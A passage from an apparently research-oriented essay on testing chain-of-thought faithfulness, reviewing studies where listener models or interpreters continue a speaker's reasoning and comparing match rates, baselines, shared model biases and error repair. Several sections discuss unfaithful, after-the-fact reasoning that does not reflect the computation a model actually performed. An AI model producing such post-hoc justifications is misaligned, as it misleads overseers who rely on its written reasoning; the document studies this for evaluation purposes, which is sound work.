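Aggarwal and colleagues tested both formats, giving each receiving model another model's whole chain. The two models agreed on 96.6% and 96.0% of questions in two datasets with numerical answers, and on 81.9% and 80.5% in two multiple-choice datasets. The researchers offer two explanations for the gap, which they couldn't separate. An argument may leave several options open, while a calculation leads to one number, and the receiving models already knew many of the multiple-choice answers, so they could rely on that knowledge instead of the chain. Much of the gap comes from one of the seven receiving models, Mistral-7B, which agreed on only 42% and 33%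 of the multiple-choice questions. The other six averaged between 88% and 89% on both of those datasets.

Free-form answers are harder to compare. A program can treat "29" and "29 pens" as equal, but it can't recognize every way of phrasing a sentence. Pal and colleagues required an exact match for clinical values and used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, for written instructions. A tester who wants a yes or no from BERTScore has to choose a threshold. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" can also still score as similar.

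A further language model could also decide whether two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that even fairly small recent models agree with human graders about as often as the graders agree with each other. The paper uses the correct answer as the reference, but soft execution would have to use the speaker's answer instead.

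Lu and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues and *Beyond Correctness* all count how often the second model gets the *correct* answer, which shows whether a chain is useful. A test of faithfulness also has to work on chains that lead to mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues consider agreement on wrong answers more informative than agreement on correct ones, because two models may each reach the right answer on their own but are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. If the speaker had miscalculated 36 − 15 as 31 and ended on 39, a listener that also answered 39 would almost certainly have got it from the prefix.

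### Faithfulness as a "multi-party property"

A match shows that a listener reached the speaker's answer from the question and the prefix. Sivakumaran and colleagues also want to use matches to learn about the speaker. They argue that correctness can be defined objectively, but that their "multi-party" kind of faithfulness depends on the listener, which should be about as capable as the speaker. If listeners reach different answers from the same prefix, the prefix doesn't clearly lead to the speaker's answer. Rewarding the speaker for chains that listeners can follow should therefore make its reasoning more faithful.

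If "faithful" has its usual meaning, this argument also needs the premise that reasoning others can follow is more likely to be the reasoning the speaker used. The paper acknowledges that this is a hypothesis. Its stated "main assumption" is different, namely that listeners are more likely to converge on the speaker's answer if the speaker's reasoning is logically sound. Even if this is true, a chain of reasoning can be a valid proof without being the computation the speaker performed, as *State over Tokens* (2025) points out.

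The hypothesis is reasonable. If a speaker relies on its written steps, they must contain information it needs, and a similar model can probably use that information too. Text written to justify an answer the speaker has already reached needn't contain anything useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. The hypothesis should therefore be most reliable on problems that the speaker can't solve without writing out the steps.

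But after-the-fact reasoning can also be easy to follow, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. The more common such chains are, the weaker a match is as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a speaker's chains are faithful, and that listeners match on 90% of the faithful chains and 80% of the unfaithful ones. A match then raises the probability that a chain is faithful from 50% to only 53%. If listeners matched on just 30% of the unfaithful chains, it would rise to 75%. To measure these rates, researchers would first need to know which chains are faithful.

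A mismatch is also ambiguous, since a listener may fail to reach the conclusion of a faithful chain, as Aggarwal and colleagues note. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 speakers that Roytburg and colleagues tested, but its chains ranked eleventh for how much they helped the small models on average. Those chains are concise and may skip steps that a small model needs. But the third most accurate speaker, Kimi-K2-Thinking, ranked first, so accurate speakers aren't always less helpful. REMUL's condition that listeners be similarly capable should reduce the problem.

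Other researchers who make similar measurements are more cautious about calling them faithfulness. Roytburg and colleagues say they are measuring legibility, and Pal and colleagues describe agreement between models as related to faithfulness but different from it. Pal and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, who tended to give better clarity ratings to chains that produced more agreement between models. The survey compared only four ways of producing chains, but it suggests that agreement may partly reflect plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing with faithfulness.

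### Selection and inference

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes an earlier system that largely avoids the need for this premise by making language models reach the answer through the written steps. The system separates choosing information from drawing conclusions. Sivakumaran and colleagues cite it as an example of soft execution.

The system starts with a question and a list of statements. In one example, the question is how best to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The statements are that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, that airports have runways, and that more pathways usually mean less congestion. A *selection* model reads the question and picks statements to combine. It outputs only their labels, so that it can't make up facts. An *inference* model then receives the chosen statements without the question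 and writes what follows from them, in this case that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes.

The system adds this conclusion to the list and repeats the process. In the second round, it concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion. After each round, a third model, the *halter*, judges whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If it is, the halter picks the answer option closest to the conclusion, without seeing the question again. If the system runs out of rounds, it answers "Unknown". A few months earlier, *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) alternated the same two steps by prompting a general-purpose model, without training it specially for either.

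Creswell and Shanahan call a system faithful if its computations mirror the definition of logical validity. Each step may use only the given statements and earlier conclusions, and each new conclusion must follow from them. The design enforces the first requirement, but the inference model can still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow.

Replacing the statements with ones from a different problem tested whether the system relied on them. Its accuracy on school science questions fell from 72.4% to 9.4%. Accuracy fell less, from 64.6% to 30.0%, for a model that wrote a proof and an answer in one go, so that model must have answered many questions from memory or by guessing.

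In REMUL, a listener reads part of a chain after the speaker has already answered, and the tester uses a match between their answers as evidence about the speaker. Creswell and Shanahan's system has no separate speaker to match, because its models produce the answer together. Its inference model can't skip the reasoning and answer the question directly, because it never sees the question. A REMUL listener sees the question and might be able to answer it without the partial chain. But Creswell and Shanahan's system needs a supply of relevant statements and specially trained models, and it can't check a chain that another model has already written. Its selection model also sees the question, so it could favor an answer from the start and choose statements to support it. The written steps would show how those statements lead to the answer, but not why the model chose them.

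## Where a program and a language model part on the same reasoning

Suppose the chain for the pen problem begins with a mistake and says that three boxes of 12 pens make 38 pens. As a program, the chain would be:

```python
pens = 38
pens = pens - 15
pens = pens + 8
```

Python runs these lines and returns 31 because the model wrote the wrong product, 38, into the code. If the model had written `3 * 12`, Python would have calculated 36 and returned 29.

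A listener given the same mistake in English may use the 38 and answer 31, as Python does. It may work out that 3 × 12 is 36 and answer 29, perhaps without mentioning the correction. It may also make its own mistake, such as computing 38 − 15 as 13, and answer 21. An interpreter neither corrects a chain's mistakes nor adds its own, apart from rare bugs like the one in Lean's kernel.

Repairs can make the match rate too low or too high. If the speaker relied on its 38 and answered 31, its chain may be entirely faithful, but a listener that repairs the step won't match. If the speaker wrote 38 and still answered 29, its answer didn't follow from its written steps, but a listener that makes the same repair will match anyway. Python would return 31, which shows the mismatch.

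### Predicting what a program returns

Lyu and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of executor by removing the solver from Faithful Chain-of-Thought. Codex still wrote a program for each question but then had to predict the program's result itself. The table shows these results beside their other results for Codex. The "no solver" column is the accuracy with the solver, minus the reported drop or plus the reported gain.

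| Dataset | No chain | Ordinary chain | Program, solver | Program, no solver | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% | −50.8 |
| Date Understanding | 51.3% | 59.9% | 81.6% | 58.7% | −22.9 |
| CLUTRR (family puzzles) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 58.9% | 39.5% | −19.4 |
| SayCan (kitchen robot) | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.3% | 92.2% | +2.9 |

On GSM8K, Codex did hardly better when it wrote a program and then guessed the result than when it answered with no chain. This is probably because a program, unlike an ordinary chain, contains no intermediate results, such as the 36 and 21 in the pen problem. The prompt put the answer straight after the program, so Codex could not write such numbers down first. The test therefore compares running the program in Python with having a 2022 model state the result at once. A model that traces the program line by line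 might do much better.

Lyu and colleagues offer two explanations for the different result on SayCan. First, the robot has only three predefined actions, so the task may be easy enough that the solver is unnecessary. All versions of the prompt scored around 90%. Second, the answer is a list of actions, each of which corresponds directly to one step in the program. In the other three datasets, the answer is a single number or phrase that appears only after all the steps have run.

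### Letting a model run the lines that Python can't

Some steps are very hard to write as code. Nobody has a reliable Python function for detecting sarcasm, for example. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Code*, let the model write such a function's name anyway and then let a language model stand in for the interpreter when the program reaches it. One of their examples has three lines:

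```python
answer = 0
answer += is_sarcastic("you don't say")
answer += 1
```

Python runs the first line, and the system records that `answer` is 0. The second line fails because `is_sarcastic` doesn't exist. The system catches the error and gives a language model the question, the earlier lines and the recorded values. The model judges the phrase to be sarcastic and writes that `answer` is now 1. Python then runs the third line and gets 2.

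The same procedure works inside loops. In another example, someone has an orange, a violin, two peaches, an apple, a pepper and three plums, and asks how many fruits they have. The model classifies each object as a fruit or not, and Python counts the fruits and returns 7.

This mixes programmatic and soft execution. In the earlier question about whether a pear sinks, the model supplied the pear's density before the program ran, whereas in Chain of Code it supplies its judgments during the run. The Python lines still show exactly how those judgments produce the answer, but nothing shows how the model made them. Like the selection model in Creswell and Shanahan's system, the model has the question as input, so it could make judgments that lead to an answer it was already likely to give.

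Li and colleagues compared several ways of executing programs on 23 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The full method scored 84%. Python alone scored 48%, because any program it couldn't run counted as a failure, and it failed on almost all the tasks that weren't algorithmic. The language model alone scored 57% when it gave only the program's final answer, and 63% when it wrote out the variables' values as it went.

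Ordinary chains scored 72% on the same tasks, so tracing a program was harder for this model than reasoning in English, even when it could write down the intermediate values. A simpler mixture, in which Python tried to run the whole program and the model traced it only if Python failed, scored 82%, nearly as high as the full method. Li and colleagues expect a bigger difference between the two on tasks that need calculation and judgment to alternate, such as having a robot identify objects before sorting them.

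### One plan, three ways to carry it out

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, separated making a plan from carrying it out. A model first wrote a formal plan, which was a Python program for mathematics and a set of logical statements for logic problems. It then either answered at once or worked through the plan step by step. In a third condition, a solver ran the plan. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

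| Dataset | Model answers at once | Model works through the plan | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.2% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K-Hard (larger numbers) | 15.8% | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| ContextHub (simpler deductive problems) | 53.5% | 65.5% | 91.7% |
| FOLIO (logic in everyday language) | 72.9% | 73.9% | 70.0% |

On GSM8K, working through the steps closed the gap completely. The gap returned when the researchers used a version of the dataset with larger numbers, which make arithmetic harder for a language model. The solver's accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 68.0%. Python can add large numbers as reliably as small ones, so that drop must come from the programs or the altered questions.

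The solver's weakness was that it couldn't run some of the plans. A language model can usually still interpret a plan with a misplaced bracket, but a solver can't run it. On FOLIO, 16.7% of the plans for Llama 3.1 70B failed, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses. For the much smaller Mistral 7B, 46.8% of the plans failed.

The solver's plans came from different prompts, so the two executors didn't receive identical text, and some of the differences in the table may come from better or worse plans. Sprague and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver.

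### How far the gap has closed

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed that problem in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* by giving both executors the same code. Six models each wrote a Python program for a problem, simulated it in words and gave an answer. The researchers then ran the same program in Python. The problems came from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, finding paths through networks and optimization.

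The models' answers were right 17.4% of the time when they simulated running their code and 48.8% of the time when Python ran it. The same models scored 17.2% when they reasoned only in English, so writing code hardly helped unless Python ran it.

The two executors also failed on different problems. In 33.08% of cases Python was right and the model's simulation was wrong, and in 1.61% it was the other way around. The paper expresses the gap in error rates as

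```
Pr(C) · e − Pr(not C) · r
```

Here C means that running the program gives the right answer, e is how often the simulation is wrong in those cases, and r is how often it is right in the others. The first product is 33.08% and the second is 1.61%. Since C held 48.84% of the time, the models got the wrong answer for about 68% of the programs that give the right answer when run (e), and the right answer for about 3% of the rest (r).

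Even that 3% is an upper limit on repair, because the model may have ignored the program and answered from the question, and some programs failed only because they ran out of time. Of the programs that failed in Python, about 70% ran normally and returned a wrong answer. The rest had syntax errors, crashed or took too long.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the language of the reasoning was to blame. They translated programs into English and added the translation to the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 then got 52.0% right, compared with 39.0% with only the question and 56.5% with its own English reasoning. The translation therefore kept most of what the model needed, which supports their view that the weak point was execution.

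The six models were mostly small or fairly old. In a smaller test of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 41.4% by simulation and 54.0% with Python, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.4% and 77.5%. The gap looks much smaller, but the simulation and Python percentages cover different sets of problems, apparently because the researchers excluded responses they couldn't parse. For Claude Opus 4.6, only 158 simulations and 138 Python runs remained, so its four-point difference could easily come from which problems were excluded.

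*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how long a procedure a model can carry out when it doesn't have to plan anything. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a number. The model then received a list of words and had to look up their numbers and add them. The longest list on which a model was right at least 80% of the time was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

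Such long runs require very reliable steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 69 steps. To be right 80% of the time, a model needs about 99.8% accuracy per step over 120 steps and about 99.99% over 2,176 steps.

The same study found that models still need to write down the steps. Without them, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers, which resembles Codex's failure on GSM8K. Adding numbers is also easier than tracing most programs, because a sum can be split into parts and added in any order, while a line in a program often depends on the result of the one before it.

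Some newer models are trained to trace code. *CWM* (2025) presents a model trained to predict what a Python program does, line by line. On a test that asks what short Python functions return, it scored 94% when it reasoned in English, 88% when it wrote a full trace, and about two-thirds without reasoning. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes CWM's line-by-line predictions as reliable and builds on them by training models to predict a program's state after a debugging command, such as running to a chosen line.

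A recent reasoning model will almost always get the same result as Python on a calculation as short as the pen problem. The two still differ on long procedures, large numbers and searches through many possibilities, though probably less than in these tests, because developers have since released stronger models.

Adding more listeners won't necessarily remove the remaining errors. Majority voting helps when listeners make different mistakes, because their wrong answers disagree with one another. But *LEAD* (2026) found that voting doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong on one step of a long procedure, even if it handles all the other steps well. A model may also follow the rules it expects instead of the rules it has been given. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) had models act as interpreters, with the programming language's rules in the prompt, and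 found that they leaned on their priors rather than on those rules.

### How often models repair a mistake

Tong and colleagues found few repairs, but their models were executing whole programs. A language model that is given the start of an English chain of reasoning has more chances to depart from the original reasoning, because it writes the remaining steps itself.

One way to measure recovery is to take a chain that ended in a wrong answer, keep a prefix and have a model finish it many times. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) did this with failed chains by Qwen3-4B on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers cut each chain at ten evenly spaced points and generated 16 completions from each prefix. In the chains the paper plots, completions from early prefixes often reached the right answer, but at some point the success rate dropped sharply and stayed low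 for later prefixes.

The drop roughly shows where a chain went wrong, so the success rate after each step can label that step without anyone reading the chain. But the label measures whether the model can still recover, so a wrong step can get a good label. The 38 in the pen chain probably would, because many models would correct it.

Even a model that can solve a problem will usually follow a wrong chain of reasoning if it gets enough of it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in accuracy. The researchers chose 2,147 mathematics questions that a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got right in at least 121 of 128 attempts, and took one of its failed attempts at each. As the model received more of the failed chain, its accuracy tended to fall from nearly 100% toward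 zero, though not always steadily.

In both studies, the model finished its own chains of reasoning. A model from another developer may not miss the same errors, so it might repair more of them. But an early prefix of a failed chain may not contain a mistake yet, in which case completing it correctly involves no repair.

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) deals with that second problem by locating the point where a chain first went wrong. The researchers kept everything before that point and generated new completions. Some failures persisted, but in other cases a new completion reached the right answer from the same valid prefix, so the original failure came from how the model continued the prefix.

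Models seem to have limited ability to recover from mistakes that really are in the text. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a reasoning model's first step was wrong, its final answer was likely to be wrong too, and the researchers think people have overstated these models' ability to correct themselves. This is only a correlation, and hard questions could cause both errors. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that models planning step by step rarely recovered after an early wrong move, but recovered consistently with a method that looked ahead and evaluated whole sequences of moves.

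A mistake can also lead a language model to make more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the history of a conversation, models that didn't reason before answering became less accurate on later turns, and this happened to larger models too. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected even when all the earlier answers were wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. In soft execution, the listener probably can't avoid the problem so easily, because it has to continue the reasoning that contains the mistake.

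Training can make repairs more common. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues trained their model to continue from misleading prefixes that it recovered from about half the time. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, and it became better at recovering from wrong steps. It also gained slightly less from correct steps than models with ordinary training, which suggests that it followed them less closely. Such training is useful for getting right answers, but it is a drawback in a listener that is supposed to carry out what the speaker wrote.

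### Finding the cause of a disagreement

If Python and a listener reach different answers, a tester should first check that they received the same reasoning. In the pen problem, the listener might have received the English sentence with the 38, and Python a program with `3 * 12`. The listener's 31 and Python's 29 would then both be correct for the input each received, and the translation would have caused the difference. If Python returns no answer, the program is at fault, though the reasoning it was meant to express may still be sound.

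If the reasoning was the same, the tester can compare the values after each line to see how the results diverged, which final answers alone don't show. For the faulty pen program, Python gets 38, 23 and 31. A listener that writes 38, 13 and 21 made a mistake on the second line, and one that writes 36, 21 and 29 corrected the first. If a listener writes 38 and 23 but then answers 29, its answer didn't come from the steps it wrote, and it may have worked out the problem separately.

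Running the listener again can help, because random slips should produce various answers while a repair should keep producing 29. But as *LEAD* found, a model can also make the same mistake every time. A more direct test is to correct the 38 to 36 and compare the results. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) makes a similar comparison, measuring accuracy with and without an unhelpful thought inserted into the model's reasoning. The pen listener is relying on the number in the prefix if it answers 31 from the faulty version and 29 from the corrected one, but not if it answers 29 from both.

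The more likely explanation for a disagreement also depends on which model finishes the reasoning. In the main experiment by Tong and colleagues, when only Python or the model was right, it was Python about 95% of the time, so an error by the model was by far the best guess. A strong reasoning model rarely makes an error on a calculation as short as the pen problem. If it disagrees with Python there, it has more likely corrected a mistake in the original reasoning. A tester who counts that as a failure may be penalizing the model that wrote the reasoning, even though it reported its own mistake faithfully.

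## Why a listener may reach the same answer without following the reasoning

In the pen example, seven of the nine listener answers matched the speaker's 29, a match rate of 0.78. The speaker's reasoning may not have led the listeners to 29, because they also had the question, some prefixes already contained the number, and language models tend to behave alike. Each of these can produce a match even if the argument in the prefix has no effect, so each needs its own control.

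### When the question is enough

The pen problem is easy enough for many models to solve unaided. To find out how much this matters, a tester can give the same listeners only the question and count how often they reach the speaker's answer. This share is the no-prefix baseline. The *lift* is what the prefix adds to it:

```
lift = match rate − no-prefix baseline
```

Suppose the match rate is 0.78, and each of the three listeners also answers the question three times without seeing the reasoning. If six of those nine answers are 29, the baseline is 0.67 and the lift is only 0.11, so most of the matches would have happened anyway. If two of the nine are 29, the baseline is 0.22 and the lift is 0.56.

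Lift is noisier than the match rate because it is the difference between two estimates. With nine independent runs of each kind, it will typically be off by about 0.2. A measured lift of 0.56 is well above that error, but with a measured lift of 0.11, the true lift could easily be zero. The tester would need about 130 runs of each kind to reduce the typical error to half of 0.11.

A high baseline also leaves little room for lift. If listeners reach the speaker's answer 95% of the time without seeing the prefix, the lift can't exceed 0.05, even if they follow every line of it. So a small lift on an easy question doesn't show that they ignored the prefix. The most informative questions are those where listeners seldom reach the speaker's answer on their own.

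The two conditions should differ only in the prefix, so listeners should be free to write out their own steps in both. If they have to answer the bare question immediately but can reason after a prefix, the lift will include the benefit of being allowed to reason.

Creswell and Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a model does not have to rely on the written reasoning if it still has the question when it answers.

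### When the prefix states the answer

A prefix can produce a large lift because it contains the answer. To control for this, Pal and colleagues instructed OpenAI's o4-mini to edit the chains by deleting every sentence that directly states the final answer, result or conclusion, and keeping every sentence that helps someone think about the problem exactly as written.

In the pen chain, this would remove the last line, "The shop has 29 pens now." The line before it, "21 + 8 = 29", is harder to classify because it is a step that also states the answer. Listeners can copy the 29 if the line stays, but removing it makes them do the last step themselves, so the test covers less of the chain. Calculations often end with a line like this, so a tester should read a sample of the edited chains.

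Removing the stated answers from the reasoning chains mattered most for the weakest of the five models that Pal and colleagues tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters. With chains from GPT-OSS-20B, its accuracy on a set of medical calculations fell from 39% to 26%. It also fell by seven points with chains from each of two larger models, so the weak model had probably been copying some answers. When the weak model wrote the chains, removing the answers raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 22% to 30%, perhaps because many of those answers were wrong.

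Listeners don't always accept a stated answer, though. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning on math problems that the weaker models had solved at most once in eight attempts. On average, 18.6% of these beginnings already contained the correct answer, but the models often rejected it and went on to a wrong one. A stated answer therefore doesn't guarantee a match, although it makes a match hard to interpret.

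### When speaker and listener share a bias

Two models can also agree because they tend to make the same mistakes. The no-prefix baseline measures some of this agreement, because a listener that misreads the question the same way as the speaker will often reach the speaker's answer without any prefix.

The baseline misses a bias that affects the listener only after it has read the prefix. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country with the most kangaroos, and the prefix identifies the country as Australia. If the speaker and the listener both answer Sydney, the prefix may well have produced lift without stating the answer. But the step from Australia to Sydney came from a misconception the models share, and nothing in the prefix supports it.

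The usual control is to choose listeners unrelated to the speaker, but its benefit is limited because language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

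Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when both were wrong. But accurate models also made similar errors when they shared neither. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A more accurate listener from another company may therefore be no more independent of the model being checked.

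Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option may be far more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer to each question by chance. They then calculate

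```
κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)
```

A κ of 0 means that the pair shares no more wrong answers than expected by chance, given how likely each wrong answer is to be chosen. The maximum is 1.

Tieman and Markou also offer a way to choose listeners. To measure how similarly two models write, they compressed the models' answers to open-ended prompts together. Texts that share more patterns take up less space when compressed this way. After correcting for how often each character occurs, they found an average κ of 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference, with an average κ of 0.141 for the closest pairs and 0.139 for the most distant. A tester could therefore roughly halve the excess agreement, but not eliminate it, by choosing listeners that write differently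 from the speaker.

### Why agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence

Aggarwal and colleagues give more weight to agreement on wrong answers because two models are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose listeners given only the question reach the correct answer in 67% of runs and the speaker's wrong answer in 2%. A chain that leads to the correct answer can then produce a lift of at most 0.33, while one that leads to that wrong answer can produce a lift of up to 0.98.

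A listener's agreement with a speaker's wrong answer is evidence that it followed the reasoning only if that answer is rare without the chain, which is often not true in multiple-choice tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, without seeing one another's reasoning. A speaker and a listener might therefore agree on one of those options even if the prefix had no effect on the listener. A tester should measure how often the listener gives the speaker's specific wrong answer without the prefix, and preferably use questions with numerical answers.

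### Five models given the same chain

Pal and colleagues removed stated answers from the chains and also included a baseline in which models had no chain. They tested five models, with between 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. In MedCalc-Bench, a model is given a note about a patient and calculates a clinical value. In Instruction Induction, it is given five pairs of inputs and outputs and states the rule that connects them.

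In the baseline, the space where a model normally reasons was empty, so it had to answer immediately. In another condition, each model wrote its own chain of reasoning. In the *transfer* condition, it received another model's whole chain. The researchers also built *ensemble* chains one short sentence at a time. For each sentence, several models proposed candidates, and another model picked the one that was least surprising under its own predictions.

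The main measure was consistency, which is how often two models gave the same answer after receiving the same chain. The match rate instead compares a listener with the speaker. On MedCalc-Bench, consistency rose from 25% with empty chains to 66%, an increase the paper attributes to transfer and ensemble chains together. The 66% probably comes from an ensemble in which GPT-OSS-20B picked the sentences, since those ensembles did much better than other combinations. On Instruction Induction, an ensemble chain raised consistency from 54% to 62%.

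For comparison, a single model's consistency with itself on MedCalc-Bench ranged from 20% to about 50%. Giving different models the same good chain of reasoning could therefore make their answers match more often than one model's answers normally matched each other.

The 41-point rise on MedCalc-Bench is probably larger than a prefix would produce, because the listeners received whole chains, which left them little to work out. The baseline models also couldn't reason at all. This may not have mattered much here, since writing their own chains raised the models' average accuracy only from 29% to 32% or 33%, but accuracy and consistency don't always change together.

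Much of the agreement was on wrong answers. With a shared chain, the models' average accuracy on MedCalc-Bench never exceeded 41%. Two models can't both be correct more often than the less accurate one is, so if they agreed 66% of the time, they gave the same wrong answer in at least 25% of all comparisons. The answers were specific clinical values, so few of these matches were likely coincidences, though models can get a medical formula wrong in the same way.

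There is even better evidence that the chains influenced the listeners. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with an empty chain, but only 24% with chains written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even with the stated answers removed.

Shared bias is harder to rule out in this experiment. At least three of the five models come from the Qwen family or build on it, so some of the listeners are related. Two models also agreed more often when one of them had written the chain. Pal and colleagues caution that different models may share a bias toward a particular explanation, in which case their agreement might not extend to people.

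### Whether models from the same family follow each other better

If listeners follow models from their own family more easily, match rates will partly measure how closely the models are related. Lu and colleagues conclude in *Reasoning Relay* that family plays "a decisive role" in whether one model can continue another's reasoning. They tested two speakers, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B, and a smaller listener from each family on 5,000 competition mathematics problems.

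The listener was scored on how often its answer was correct, so the natural baseline is its accuracy with its own reasoning. That baseline is 36.28% for Gemma-3-1B and 47.76% for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their scores after each cut, with the change from baseline in parentheses.

| Speaker | Listener | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 41.76% (+5.5) | 49.86% (+13.6) | 55.26% (+19.0) |
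| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.60% (−4.2) | 53.24% (+5.5) | 63.80% (+16.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.16% (−0.1) | 38.50% (+2.2) | 41.98% (+5.7) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.18% (−5.6) | 46.26% (−1.5) | 50.06% (+2.3) |

The Gemma listener gained more than the Llama listener from Gemma's chains, as the researchers' claim predicts, but it also gained more from Llama's chains. The simpler explanation is that Gemma-3-1B was the weaker model and had more to gain from any help. The Llama listener also did much better with Gemma's chains than with Llama's. With 75% of a chain, it gained 16.0 points from Gemma's and 2.3 from Llama's.

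However, the speakers were not equally accurate alone, with Gemma-3-4B scoring 68.06% and Llama-3.1-70B scoring 60.80%. Comparing the gap between the two listeners on each speaker's chains allows for this difference. After the 25% cut, the Gemma listener was 1.8 points behind the Llama listener on Gemma's chains and 6.0 points behind on Llama's, so it did relatively better within its own family by about 4 points. This advantage was about the same after the 50% cut but disappeared at 75%. There may be a modest family effect when prefixes are short, but it is much smaller than the 14-point difference that the choice of speaker made to the Llama listener at 75%. Two families are also too few to show whether the effect is general.

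Accuracy also doesn't show how often the listener gave the same answer as the original model, which a match rate would. A listener that always gave Gemma-3-4B's answer would score 68.06%, because it would repeat Gemma's mistakes too. Llama-3.1-8B came close with 63.80%, but the score doesn't show whether it repeated Gemma's mistakes or made its own. The researchers also shortened the reasoning chains without removing answers already stated in them, so part of the gain at 75% may come from copying those answers.

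### Letting the speaker finish its own chain

The listener can also be the same model that wrote the reasoning. In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), a model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers cut it after each distinct stage and have the same model continue from every cut. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that keeps the first 75% of a chain, has the model write a new ending, and checks whether it reaches its original answer.

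They did this with five reasoning models on four sets of difficult mathematics and science problems. In all 20 combinations, a model was more likely to repeat a correct answer than a wrong one. The size of the difference varied a lot, as these four combinations show:

| Model and problems | Correct answers repeated | Wrong answers repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
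| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| Nemotron3-30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% |
| Nemotron2-9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% |

Iwase and colleagues use this difference to improve majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer wins. They give an answer more weight if it comes up again in the new ending. Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and the model finds the correct one with probability π. When the two endings disagree, they add equal weight to both answers and cancel out, so only repeated answers affect the result. If r_C is the chance of repeating a correct answer and r_W the chance of repeating a wrong one, the correct answer wins in the long run when

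```
π · r_C > (1 − π) · r_W,   that is,   π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)
```

Ordinary voting requires π to be above 50%, while the weighted vote requires only about 25% with the rates for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad. Real problems usually have more than two possible answers, but in practice the weighted vote still reached nearly ordinary voting's best accuracy, typically with less than a quarter as much generated text.

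Repeating an answer is therefore evidence that it is correct, but weaker evidence that the chain led to it. Models repeated correct answers more often on easier problems, as one would expect if they could also reach those answers without the chain. The repetition rates don't subtract how often models give the same answer without a prefix, and the first 75% of a chain may already state the answer. Models also sometimes repeated wrong answers very consistently, as GPT-OSS-120B did on AIME 2025. Iwase and colleagues describe repetition as a useful behavioral signal and leave open why correct chains are more reproducible.

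### Which model should listen

A speaker that finishes its own chain will have no trouble with the style or difficulty of the text, but it also has its own biases and knowledge, which make a match more likely and less informative. The listener pool that Sivakumaran and colleagues used in REMUL is a compromise, with three models from different developers, one of which was the same model as the speaker before training.

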